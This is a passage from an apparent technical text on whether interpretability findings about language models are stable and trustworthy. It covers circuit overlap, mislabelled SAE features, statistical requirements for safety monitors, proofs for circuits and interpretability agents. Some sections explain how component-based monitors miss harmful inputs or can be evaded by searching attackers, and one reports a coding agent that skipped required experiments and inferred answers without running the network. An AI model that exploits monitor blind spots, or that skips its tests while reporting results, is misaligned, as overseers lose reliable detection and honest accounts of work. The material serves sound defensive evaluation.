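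Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

J = number of parts in both circuits / number of parts in at least one of them

Two circuits of 50 parts each that share 25 contain 75 different parts in total, so their Jaccard index J is 25/75, or 0.33. That is lower than many people would expect for circuits that share half their parts. When two circuits are the same size, the fraction of each that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J).

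In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the components found depend on the data. They tested GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The models had to name the right person, choose a verb form or complete a date with a later year. The researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, kept the strongest connections, and repeated the search after changing the data.

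| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections when the index is 0.56, and about 89% when it is 0.80. Resampling was the most disruptive, possibly because it reduces the variety of examples. It draws examples at random from the original set and allows repeats, so on average it leaves out about 37% of them. The last row leaves out the verb task, so it is not quite comparable with the others.

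Part of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers measured exact effects in GPT-2-small, the effect of a typical connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Suppose two connections have average effects of 1.0 and 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. In about a quarter of samples of 100 inputs, the weaker connection will have the higher sample average. If the threshold lies between the two sample averages, the search will then keep the weaker connection and drop the stronger one.

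The search settings could matter more than the data. On the year task, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common, for an overlap index of 3/35, or 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could have been at most 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of inputs, so neither was clearly better. On the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.07, but those circuits' outputs differed from the model's on more than two-thirds of inputs, and it is not very surprising that two bad circuits have little in common. The study is good evidence against trusting a single run of this kind of search, but weaker evidence that a model has many different circuits that all work well.

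### Different connections, same mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* addresses that second question with circuits that reproduce the behaviour much better. The researchers used a copying task in which a model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They built sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed set. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit three times in each of the five conditions, using new words each time. Their method deletes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes.

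In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Both are low, but far above the score of about 0.014 expected for two random selections of the same size (about 2.8% of the model's connections). The difference between the two averages is small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the connections might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

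To test this, the researchers took the connections the search found in all five conditions and added those it found in only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97% as much as on that band, which suggests that they do little specific to it. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model. The researchers conclude that the circuits differ mostly by accident, because when several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data determine which ones the search deletes.

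A control experiment supports this. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and found that their tests detected the difference. The circuits are also unlikely to be independent copies of one mechanism, like the backups that can compensate for an edit. Removing any one circuit's connections reduced the model's accuracy to zero or almost zero, so the others could not take over.

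But circuits with the same average accuracy do not necessarily make the same mistakes. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of inputs. Their average accuracies were 86 to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 76 to 92% of inputs even if their mistakes were independent. The circuits may therefore fail on largely different inputs, which matters when a classifier's individual decisions have consequences.

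The circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92% of common-word sequences, while circuits found on common words were right on only 72% of rarer-word sequences. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. A search on typical inputs can apparently miss connections that matter for unusual ones, even if the model processes both in the same way.

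Some of the instability that Méloux and his colleagues found in Llama may be due to their use of gradients. In the largest model the Pythia researchers studied, circuits found with a gradient-based search were right on 2% of inputs, compared with 88% for circuits with the same number of connections found by deletion. Coarse evaluation can also make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

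### One task, several routes

Sometimes circuits differ because the model processes the inputs differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. Their method starts with an attention head that attends to a particular word and finds a small set of contributions from earlier components without which the head would not attend to that word. It then repeats this for the heads among those components. The method needs only one run of the model, so it is practical for large numbers of prompts.

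When the method was applied to sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something, the circuits in GPT-2-small fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller groups according to the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". The same method and task therefore revealed a different kind of variation in each model.

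Many components appeared in both of GPT-2's groups, including a head that copies the correct name to the output, but that head received different information in each group. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the correct name, Kelly, comes second, it relied on a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, it relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of important heads would have been almost the same for both groups and would not have shown this difference.

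This does not contradict the copying experiment, which varied only how common the words were. That experiment found that internal representations were interchangeable between frequency bands, but it did not test for differences between features inside a component. Franco and colleagues looked at signals on that finer scale, but did not test whether a circuit from one group would work on prompts from the other. A language model wrote their descriptions of the signals, and the descriptions fitted better than chance for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2-small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

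A developer who relies on an average circuit risks using one that describes no actual input well. The filter for malicious prompts in an earlier example seemed to have several ways of recognising a harmless prompt. If a search mixes them, it may keep the components they share and drop those that only one uses.

### Features that move, split or have the wrong name

Features add another source of variation, because researchers have to find them before they can look for a circuit. SAE training starts from random numbers, and the loss doesn't force a second run to learn the same features. Comparing two SAEs is also harder than comparing two sets of connections, which have fixed positions in the network. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers have to match them by the angle between their directions. Franco and colleagues list instability as a known drawback of SAEs. *Many Circuits,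 One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits built from features vary as much as circuits built from heads and MLPs.

The size of the SAE also matters, since larger ones tend to split broad features. A related problem, called absorption, leaves the broad feature in place but with gaps. Suppose that biographies that mention surgery always contain medical vocabulary as well, and that a surgeon's biography has activations of (1, 1): one unit for medical vocabulary and one for surgery. These two SAEs both reconstruct it perfectly:

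| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "medical vocabulary" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "surgery" feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strengths on the surgeon's biography | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second SAE has a lower penalty (the second term of the SAE loss) on surgeons and the same penalty on everyone else, so training favours it. But its "medical vocabulary" feature does not activate on surgeons. An alarm on that feature would miss all of them, and setting it to zero would not remove the medical information in their biographies. The label would still look right to anyone who checked only examples where the feature is active. A probe that reads the direction (1, 0) from the raw activations would not miss the surgeons.

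Labels can also be too narrow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined publicly available SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had labelled the features by reading passages in which they were active. One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", worked as expected. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers amplified it, Llama named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

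Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers pushed this feature far in the negative direction and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, it avoided the word "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography, and one labelled "Morocco" responded to other words containing "mor".

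These examples show why a wrong label can pass an ordinary check, but not how often labels are wrong, because Ronge and colleagues picked the examples by hand. If a feature labelled "coffee" also activates on "coffin", and 98 of the 100 passages a reviewer reads are about coffee, the label is right for 98% of them but wrong for every passage about a coffin. A monitor with an "explosives" feature could likewise sound an alarm at "explosive growth". To find such errors, a reviewer has to look for inputs that would distinguish the label from its likely alternatives, including ones where the feature should be active but is not.

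Parameter decomposition may help with splitting, since VPD used about the same number of pieces at every capacity tested. A second training run might still find different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues consider pieces that meet all of VPD's requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that real networks have such mechanisms. Requiring the output to survive many combinations of ablations should rule out more candidates than the tests on small logic networks did, but it is uncertain whether only one would remain.

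### When different components are good enough

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a classifier's behaviour without being unique, so the results on small networks need not be a problem for someone who only wants to do those things. How much stability developers need depends on what they plan to do with the components.

A monitor can remain useful even if all its components change, as long as its alarms stay accurate. Suppose two teams build monitors from different SAEs, each reading 20 features, and only five features match, giving a Jaccard index of 5/35, or 0.14. If both monitors catch the same 93 of 100 harmful sessions and raise the same false alarms, developers can use either. If they miss different sessions, then which harmful sessions go undetected depends on chance differences in training. Combining the two monitors would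 then catch more of them, though probably with more false alarms. Comparing the monitors' alarms session by session is therefore more informative than comparing their features or average accuracy.

An edit works only if it changes something the network uses. In the two-neuron network, a developer who accepted the second explanation in the table might delete v as unnecessary, and the network would then raise a false alarm for the female nurse. Two edits to different components can both work if each interrupts a necessary step. Developers can check whether an edit works by testing the edited classifier, even if they doubt the circuit that suggested it. Repeated searches are still useful, because a connection that appears in only some of them may have a substitute that could keep the unwanted behaviour going after the connection is removed.

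Explanations are the most vulnerable when analyses give different components. If one valid circuit for a profession classifier contains a feature for women's first names and another equally valid one does not, developers can't use the second to argue that the classifier ignores names. They can have more confidence in components that appear in most runs. In the copying experiment, keeping only the connections found in at least two of the three circuits from each condition raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But agreement between runs with the same method and similar data shows only that the method is consistent. If no input in the data has a woman's first name without a female pronoun, every run could miss a mechanism that uses names.

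### New data and updated models

Components that were right when developers chose them may stop being right later. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), an overview of the field, lists poor performance on changed data as a limitation of the field's methods.

When the data change, a component may stop detecting a property that is still present. Suppose a monitor for gender bias reads a feature for "she" and "her", and the website that supplies the biographies switches from the third person to the first. The feature stops activating and the monitor raises no more alarms, which looks like an improvement, but the classifier may still be using women's first names. A component can also activate when the property is absent. An alarm on the "references to coffee" feature might work well on restaurant reviews but, if the feature also responds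 to "coffin", go off constantly on messages to an undertaker.

A change of language is a more realistic case. Franco and colleagues tested a multilingual model on the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused many of the same components, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Circuits for related languages were more alike, although four languages give only six pairs to compare. If the same is true of a classifier, a direction found using English text might miss the same property in French, even though the direction is in the right head.

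Updating the model can break a monitor even if the data stay the same. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. So if developers retrain the network from scratch, there is no reason to expect neuron 12 to respond to the same property as before. Further training from the existing weights usually changes less but can still shift the direction that represents a property.

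For example, suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the reading φ·h is above 0.6, and the property it detects has a strength of 1 along φ. If an update turns the property's direction by 60°, the reading falls to 0.5 and the monitor raises no alarm. If later weights turn by the same angle, they can still read the property at full strength, so the classifier's labels and accuracy may not change, and a developer who checks only those would miss the problem. Likewise, an edit that subtracts a fixed direction removes only part of the property after the update, and may also remove part of something else.

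Changes to the model and changes to the data need different checks. After a model update, developers can run the monitor on a stored set of labelled examples and compare the alarms with the old ones. This would catch the rotated direction, but not the switch to first-person biographies, because the stored examples are in the third person. Detecting changes in the data requires new labelled examples, which are hard to get from ordinary traffic when the problem is rare. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful sessions, too few to reliably distinguish a monitor that catches 90% of them from one that catches 70%. Developers can get more examples by rewriting known harmful sessions in the style and languages of current traffic, but the rewritten sessions will cover only the kinds of harm developers already know about.

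## What evidence should be required before such components are relied on?

Claims about components are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. They judge SAEs by reconstruction error, circuits by how much of a behaviour survives, and edits by how far the output changes. Barez and colleagues add that many studies report hand-picked examples, leave out failures or never compare the method with a simple alternative. They propose a common framework with five dimensions:

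| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a component's importance score matches the effect of changing it | Correlation between the scores and the effects of ablation |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | Share of inputs on which ablating them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement between random seeds, settings or rewordings |
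| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | The three formulas below |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | How much better people predict the output with the explanation than without it |

To test attribution faithfulness in the filter for malicious prompts, researchers could remove attention heads one at a time and check whether removing those with higher influence scores harms the filter's performance more. To test human interpretability, they could measure how much an explanation helps people predict a classifier's labels. If people predict 70% of the labels correctly without the explanation and 82% with it, its utility is 0.12, however convincing it sounds.

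One measure of stability compares a component's effect across rewordings of the same input:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect / average squared effect)

If ablating a feature lowers the score by 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 on four versions of a biography, the consistency is 0.98. If the effects are 1, −1, 1 and −1, it is 0. A high value means the effect is repeatable, not that it is large, so a feature that lowers the score by exactly 0.01 every time has a consistency of 1.

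### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Let S be a set of components and let "performance" be any number that measures the behaviour, averaged over many inputs. Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated / performance of the full network)

sufficiency = performance with everything except S ablated / performance of the full network

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

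An effect is the full network's performance minus its performance with S ablated. Control behaviours are things the network should still do after the change.

Suppose female-associated wording raises a profession classifier's score for "nurse" by 2.0 on average, and developers have found 12 features that seem responsible. Ablating them reduces the increase by 1.6, to 0.4, so their necessity is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8. With only these features intact, the increase is 1.5, so their sufficiency is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. The ablation also weakens the effect of medical vocabulary by 0.3 and that of university names by 0.1, so the specificity is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8.

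These formulas can mislead, partly because they do not subtract what the network would score with everything ablated, as the faithfulness formula used by Marks and colleagues does. If a two-way classifier is right 90% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, an empty circuit has a sufficiency of 50/90, or 0.56, and ablating the entire network gives a necessity of only 0.44.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as they do in the four-person biography classifier. Replacing g with 0.5 changes every person's score for the correct profession by 1, but the average stays at 0.5, so the necessity of g is zero. The completeness measure in the table would detect this because it counts the inputs on which the effect is large in either direction, which here means all four.

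A specificity score means little without the list of control behaviours, because it depends on which ones the developers choose. In the example, adding 100 controls that each change by 0.02 would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.4, although the edit is the same.

### Comparison with random components

Ablating any 12 features might do some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests with random sets of the same size. If developers test 199 random sets and only one does as much damage as the chosen set, the chosen set ranks in the top two of 200. A random set would rank that high only 1% of the time.

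The random components should also be about as active as the chosen ones. Most SAE features are inactive on any given input, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so a random sample from the whole SAE is too weak a baseline. Fair comparisons can change the conclusion. For instance, in the experiment with captions about guns, changing random edges achieved roughly two-fifths of the improvement.

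Barez and colleagues also suggest comparisons with single neurons, random directions and, where labels are available, ordinary probes. They acknowledge that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, so researchers will have to calibrate them on real cases. A method that does well on one task may do badly on another. Testing all five dimensions takes substantial resources and may be impractical in large studies, and the human studies are slow and subjective. Developers with limited resources should therefore start with the tests that matter for their intended use.

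### Requirements for a monitor

A monitor's detection rate, or recall, is informative only at a stated false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every session catches all the harmful ones. Developers should set the threshold on one sample of harmless sessions, fix it, and then measure both rates on new sessions. The first sample has to be large. If the threshold flags 10 of 10,000 harmless sessions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

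The number of harmful test cases limits what developers can claim about misses. If a monitor misses a fraction p of harmful sessions, the chance that it catches all n in an independent sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 30 harmful cases and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 10%. A claim that it is under 1% needs about 300 cases without a miss, and more if the monitor misses any:

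| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Harmful cases needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 |

The same rule applies to false alarms. When harmful sessions are rare, a useful monitor may need a false-alarm rate below 0.09%, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. Showing this takes about 3,300 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

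The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the monitor will face. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. If harmful requests reach the model by several routes, such as different languages, a claim about each route needs 300 cases from that route. No sample of ordinary misuse can put a limit on the monitor's miss rate against an attacker who searches for inputs it misses.

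Developers should also run an ordinary probe on the same sessions, at the same false-alarm rate, and compare the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the component monitor catches 12 harmful sessions that the probe misses, and the probe catches 5 that the monitor misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the monitor would occur about 7% of the time. That is weak evidence that the monitor detects more harm, so the more complicated method would need some other advantage, such as alarms that reviewers can understand.

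After release, developers can insert known harmful sessions into the monitor's traffic. Inserting ten a day would give them 300 test cases after a month. If an update caused the monitor to miss 10% of such sessions, developers would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss within three days. They need to replace the inserted sessions regularly as the traffic changes.

### Requirements for an intervention

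Before relying on an intervention, developers need evidence that it has the intended effect, that its side effects are tolerable, that no group does badly under it, and that the unwanted behaviour does not return. They have to measure all of these in the complete network.

For a classifier, the most useful measure of side effects is how many labels change on inputs the edit should not affect. The 3/n rule applies too, so 300 unrelated inputs without a changed label support a claim that the edit changes under 1% of labels on such inputs.

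Average accuracy can hide most of an edit's effect on small groups. Suppose a test set has 900 male professors and female nurses, on whom a classifier is 95% accurate, and 100 female professors and male nurses, on whom it is 50% accurate. An edit changes these figures to 93% and 80%. Overall accuracy rises only from 90.5% to 91.7%, although accuracy on the smaller group rises by 30 percentage points. Accuracy measured on a small group is also imprecise. With 50 people and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

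To find out whether the behaviour returns, developers can test inputs that use each suspected path separately, then train the edited classifier further on ordinary data. They should compare how many examples it needs to relearn the behaviour with how many a classifier that never had the behaviour needs to learn it. If the edited classifier needs 50 examples and the other needs 5,000, the edit probably suppressed the mechanism without removing it.

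### Circuits with a proof

All of these tests use sampled inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a specified range. The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes one input and produces both outputs. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a stated amount anywhere in the range. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit's output stays within that amount of the full network's.

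One of their networks, which has 72 convolutional filters, classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each circuit, the researchers chose three correctly classified test photographs from one category. The proof covers every picture that differs from one of the three by at most 0.015 in each input value, a change that is almost impossible to see. When all filters outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuit's score for the correct category must stay within 2 of the full network's score on every one of these pictures.

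For comparison, an ordinary search checked only the three photographs themselves. The researchers then used the verifier to test whether its circuits met the limit across the whole range. They did the same for three other networks:

| Task | Ordinary circuits that met the limit | Average size: ordinary, proven | Average search time: ordinary, proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 filters | 0.23 s, 2,971 s |
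| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 neurons | 0.31 s, 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 filters | 0.11 s, 991 s |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 filters | 0.01 s, 180 s |

The proven circuits all met the limit, as the procedure requires, but more than half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 circuits did not, even though they matched the network on the original photographs. Adding about three filters on average fixed this, but the search took roughly 13,000 times as long, or about 50 minutes per circuit.

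A circuit that misses the limit may still choose the same label. When the researchers instead required the correct digit to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits for handwritten digits passed. This criterion is closer to what a classifier's users care about, and the advantage of the proof is smaller under it.

In one CIFAR-10 example, the ordinary and proven circuits for a picture of a bird shared three first-layer filters, and the proven circuit had a fourth. The researchers altered the picture slightly, mostly below the bird. In the altered area, the three shared filters had negative or near-zero activations, while the extra filter had strongly positive ones. This suggests why the extra filter might help under such changes, but it is an observation about one picture, not part of the proof.

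The result also depends on what happens to the filters outside the circuit. In a separate experiment, the researchers let those filters take any values they could reach on inputs in the specified range, instead of fixing them at zero. The proven CIFAR-10 circuits then contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, or 91%, which makes them hardly simpler as explanations than the network itself.

Under certain conditions, combining both kinds of proof also guarantees that adding components never invalidates a circuit. A search that removes components one at a time then ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. This rules out the XOR problem, in which each component seems necessary on its own but two can be removed together.

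However, a proof about three photographs covers a fourth only if it is almost identical to one of them. The proof also compares the circuit only with the network, so if the network recognises birds partly by the sky behind them, the circuit may do so too and still satisfy the proof. The proof does not establish what any filter represents, or that removing the circuit would stop the behaviour. Covering a larger range of changes is harder. For handwritten digits, allowing changes five times as large produced circuits that contained most of the network. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, so sampling is the only option for most classifiers in use.

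### A guarantee about the choice of examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees stability rather than agreement with the network. The method runs an existing circuit search on many random parts of the dataset and counts how often each component appears. It keeps components that appear in nearly all runs, excludes those that appear in almost none, and leaves the rest undecided.

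Suppose each run leaves out each picture with a probability of 0.9, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone changes five pictures, a run avoids all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the changes cannot affect that run. At most 41% of runs can therefore drop the component, and more than half will still include it. Six changes could affect 47% of runs, which would be too many. In general, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

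r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of leaving out each picture. Because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and GPT-2. On pictures unlike those used in the search, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. Both figures are best cases. In the circuit for recognizing African crocodiles, the method kept a neuron that responds to teeth and left out one that responds to birds.

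The certification method can filter out a spurious feature that comes from a few odd pictures, but not one that appears throughout the dataset. If all the nurses in a dataset are women, changing five biographies will hardly affect the search, so the method may certify the gender features as stable parts of the circuit.

### Can automated descriptions be trusted?

Large networks have too many components for people to describe by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to describe them. Some of these models work as agents that choose experiments, run them and revise their explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that people had already explained. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received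 a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

Agreement with published descriptions was weak evidence, because Claude could list the heads and roles in one of the circuits from memory and guess the general mechanism of another. The published descriptions were also not always right. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

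Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well heads had been grouped by function, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, an agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The test can show that two heads belong together, but the description of what they do may still be wrong.

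Explanations of components can be tested more strictly when the correct answers are known. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. They asked four language models to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles and describe it in words. The best model assigned 79% correctly, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The models did less well at describing the components, with a best average score of 0.59, where 1 means that every description is correct.

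The three stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, but more often had problems testing those explanations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 93% of the time but designed weaker tests. When Khan and colleagues let a standard coding agent work without their prescribed steps, it changed a component and measured the effect in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it inferred the answer from examples without loading the network.

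Good results on the small transformers did not carry over reliably to a real model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for its descriptions of the small transformers, but it correctly described only one of ten components in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini often mistook components that only correlated with the answer for ones that helped produce it. Ten components are too few to rank the three models, but they show that such mistakes also occur with real networks.

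An automated description of a component is a reasonable first guess. Before relying on it, developers should check that it predicts when the component will be active on new inputs and, if they plan to intervene, what changing the component will do. They should also review the experiments run by the agent that wrote the description, since the description may sound correct even if the agent's test failed or it ran no test.

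### How SHIFT measures up

SHIFT, the method that removed gender features from a classifier of nurses and professors, is a good test case for these requirements. In the table, "open" means that the question cannot be answered from the accuracies Marks and colleagues measured.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | Passed: the classifier's labels became almost independent of gender |
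| Worst group | Passed: accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after further training |
| Behaviour does not return | Passed one test: further training on the biased data did not bring it back |
| Side effects | Partly tested: accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell about as much as expected, but other inputs are open |
| Comparison with simpler methods | Partly tested: SHIFT beat a concept bottleneck, but not against a gender direction taken from other text |
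| Stability | Open: a second SAE might lead to different features |
| Human judgement | Open: the judges already knew about the bias |
| New settings | Open: the test covered only two professions |

A later paper, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, raises another doubt. It tested ablating only the ten features located before the network's first layer, where each feature can respond only to an individual token. This gave an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for ablating all 55 features, and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 76.0%. Ablating only the other features gave an accuracy of 84%.

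Each part alone achieved more than 80% of the original improvement, so their effects overlap heavily. This is probably because the later features depend on the early ones, so interrupting either step blocks much of the signal. The repair still works, but if ten features for individual words account for most of the improvement, deleting words such as "she" from the biographies might work almost as well without an SAE. Future tests of SHIFT should include that baseline and a spurious feature that no short list of words can capture.

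### Stating what the evidence covers

A report on a classifier's components should let readers see which claims the tests support. The following statement is for an invented profession classifier:

> The audit team examined version 4 of the classifier, using SAE features in the MLP outputs of layers 6 to 12. It did not examine attention heads or layers 1 to 5. The SAEs leave 14% of the variance in these outputs unexplained. Reviewers could describe 31 of the 40 features with the largest effects. The team ablated the 12 that respond to gender and tested this edit on 1,600 new biographies in English, 400 for each combination of gender and profession. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 61% to 84%. The team also ablated 199 random sets of 12 similarly active features, and none raised this accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. After further training on the original data, the edited classifier's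 accuracy in the worst group was 82%. The edit changed no labels on 600 biographies without gendered wording, so with 95% confidence it changes at most 0.5% of labels on such biographies. These results support the claim that the edited classifier relies less on gender in English biographies like those tested, but they do not establish that it ignores gender. The team did not test other languages or biographies written in the first person, and the results do not apply to later versions of the classifier.
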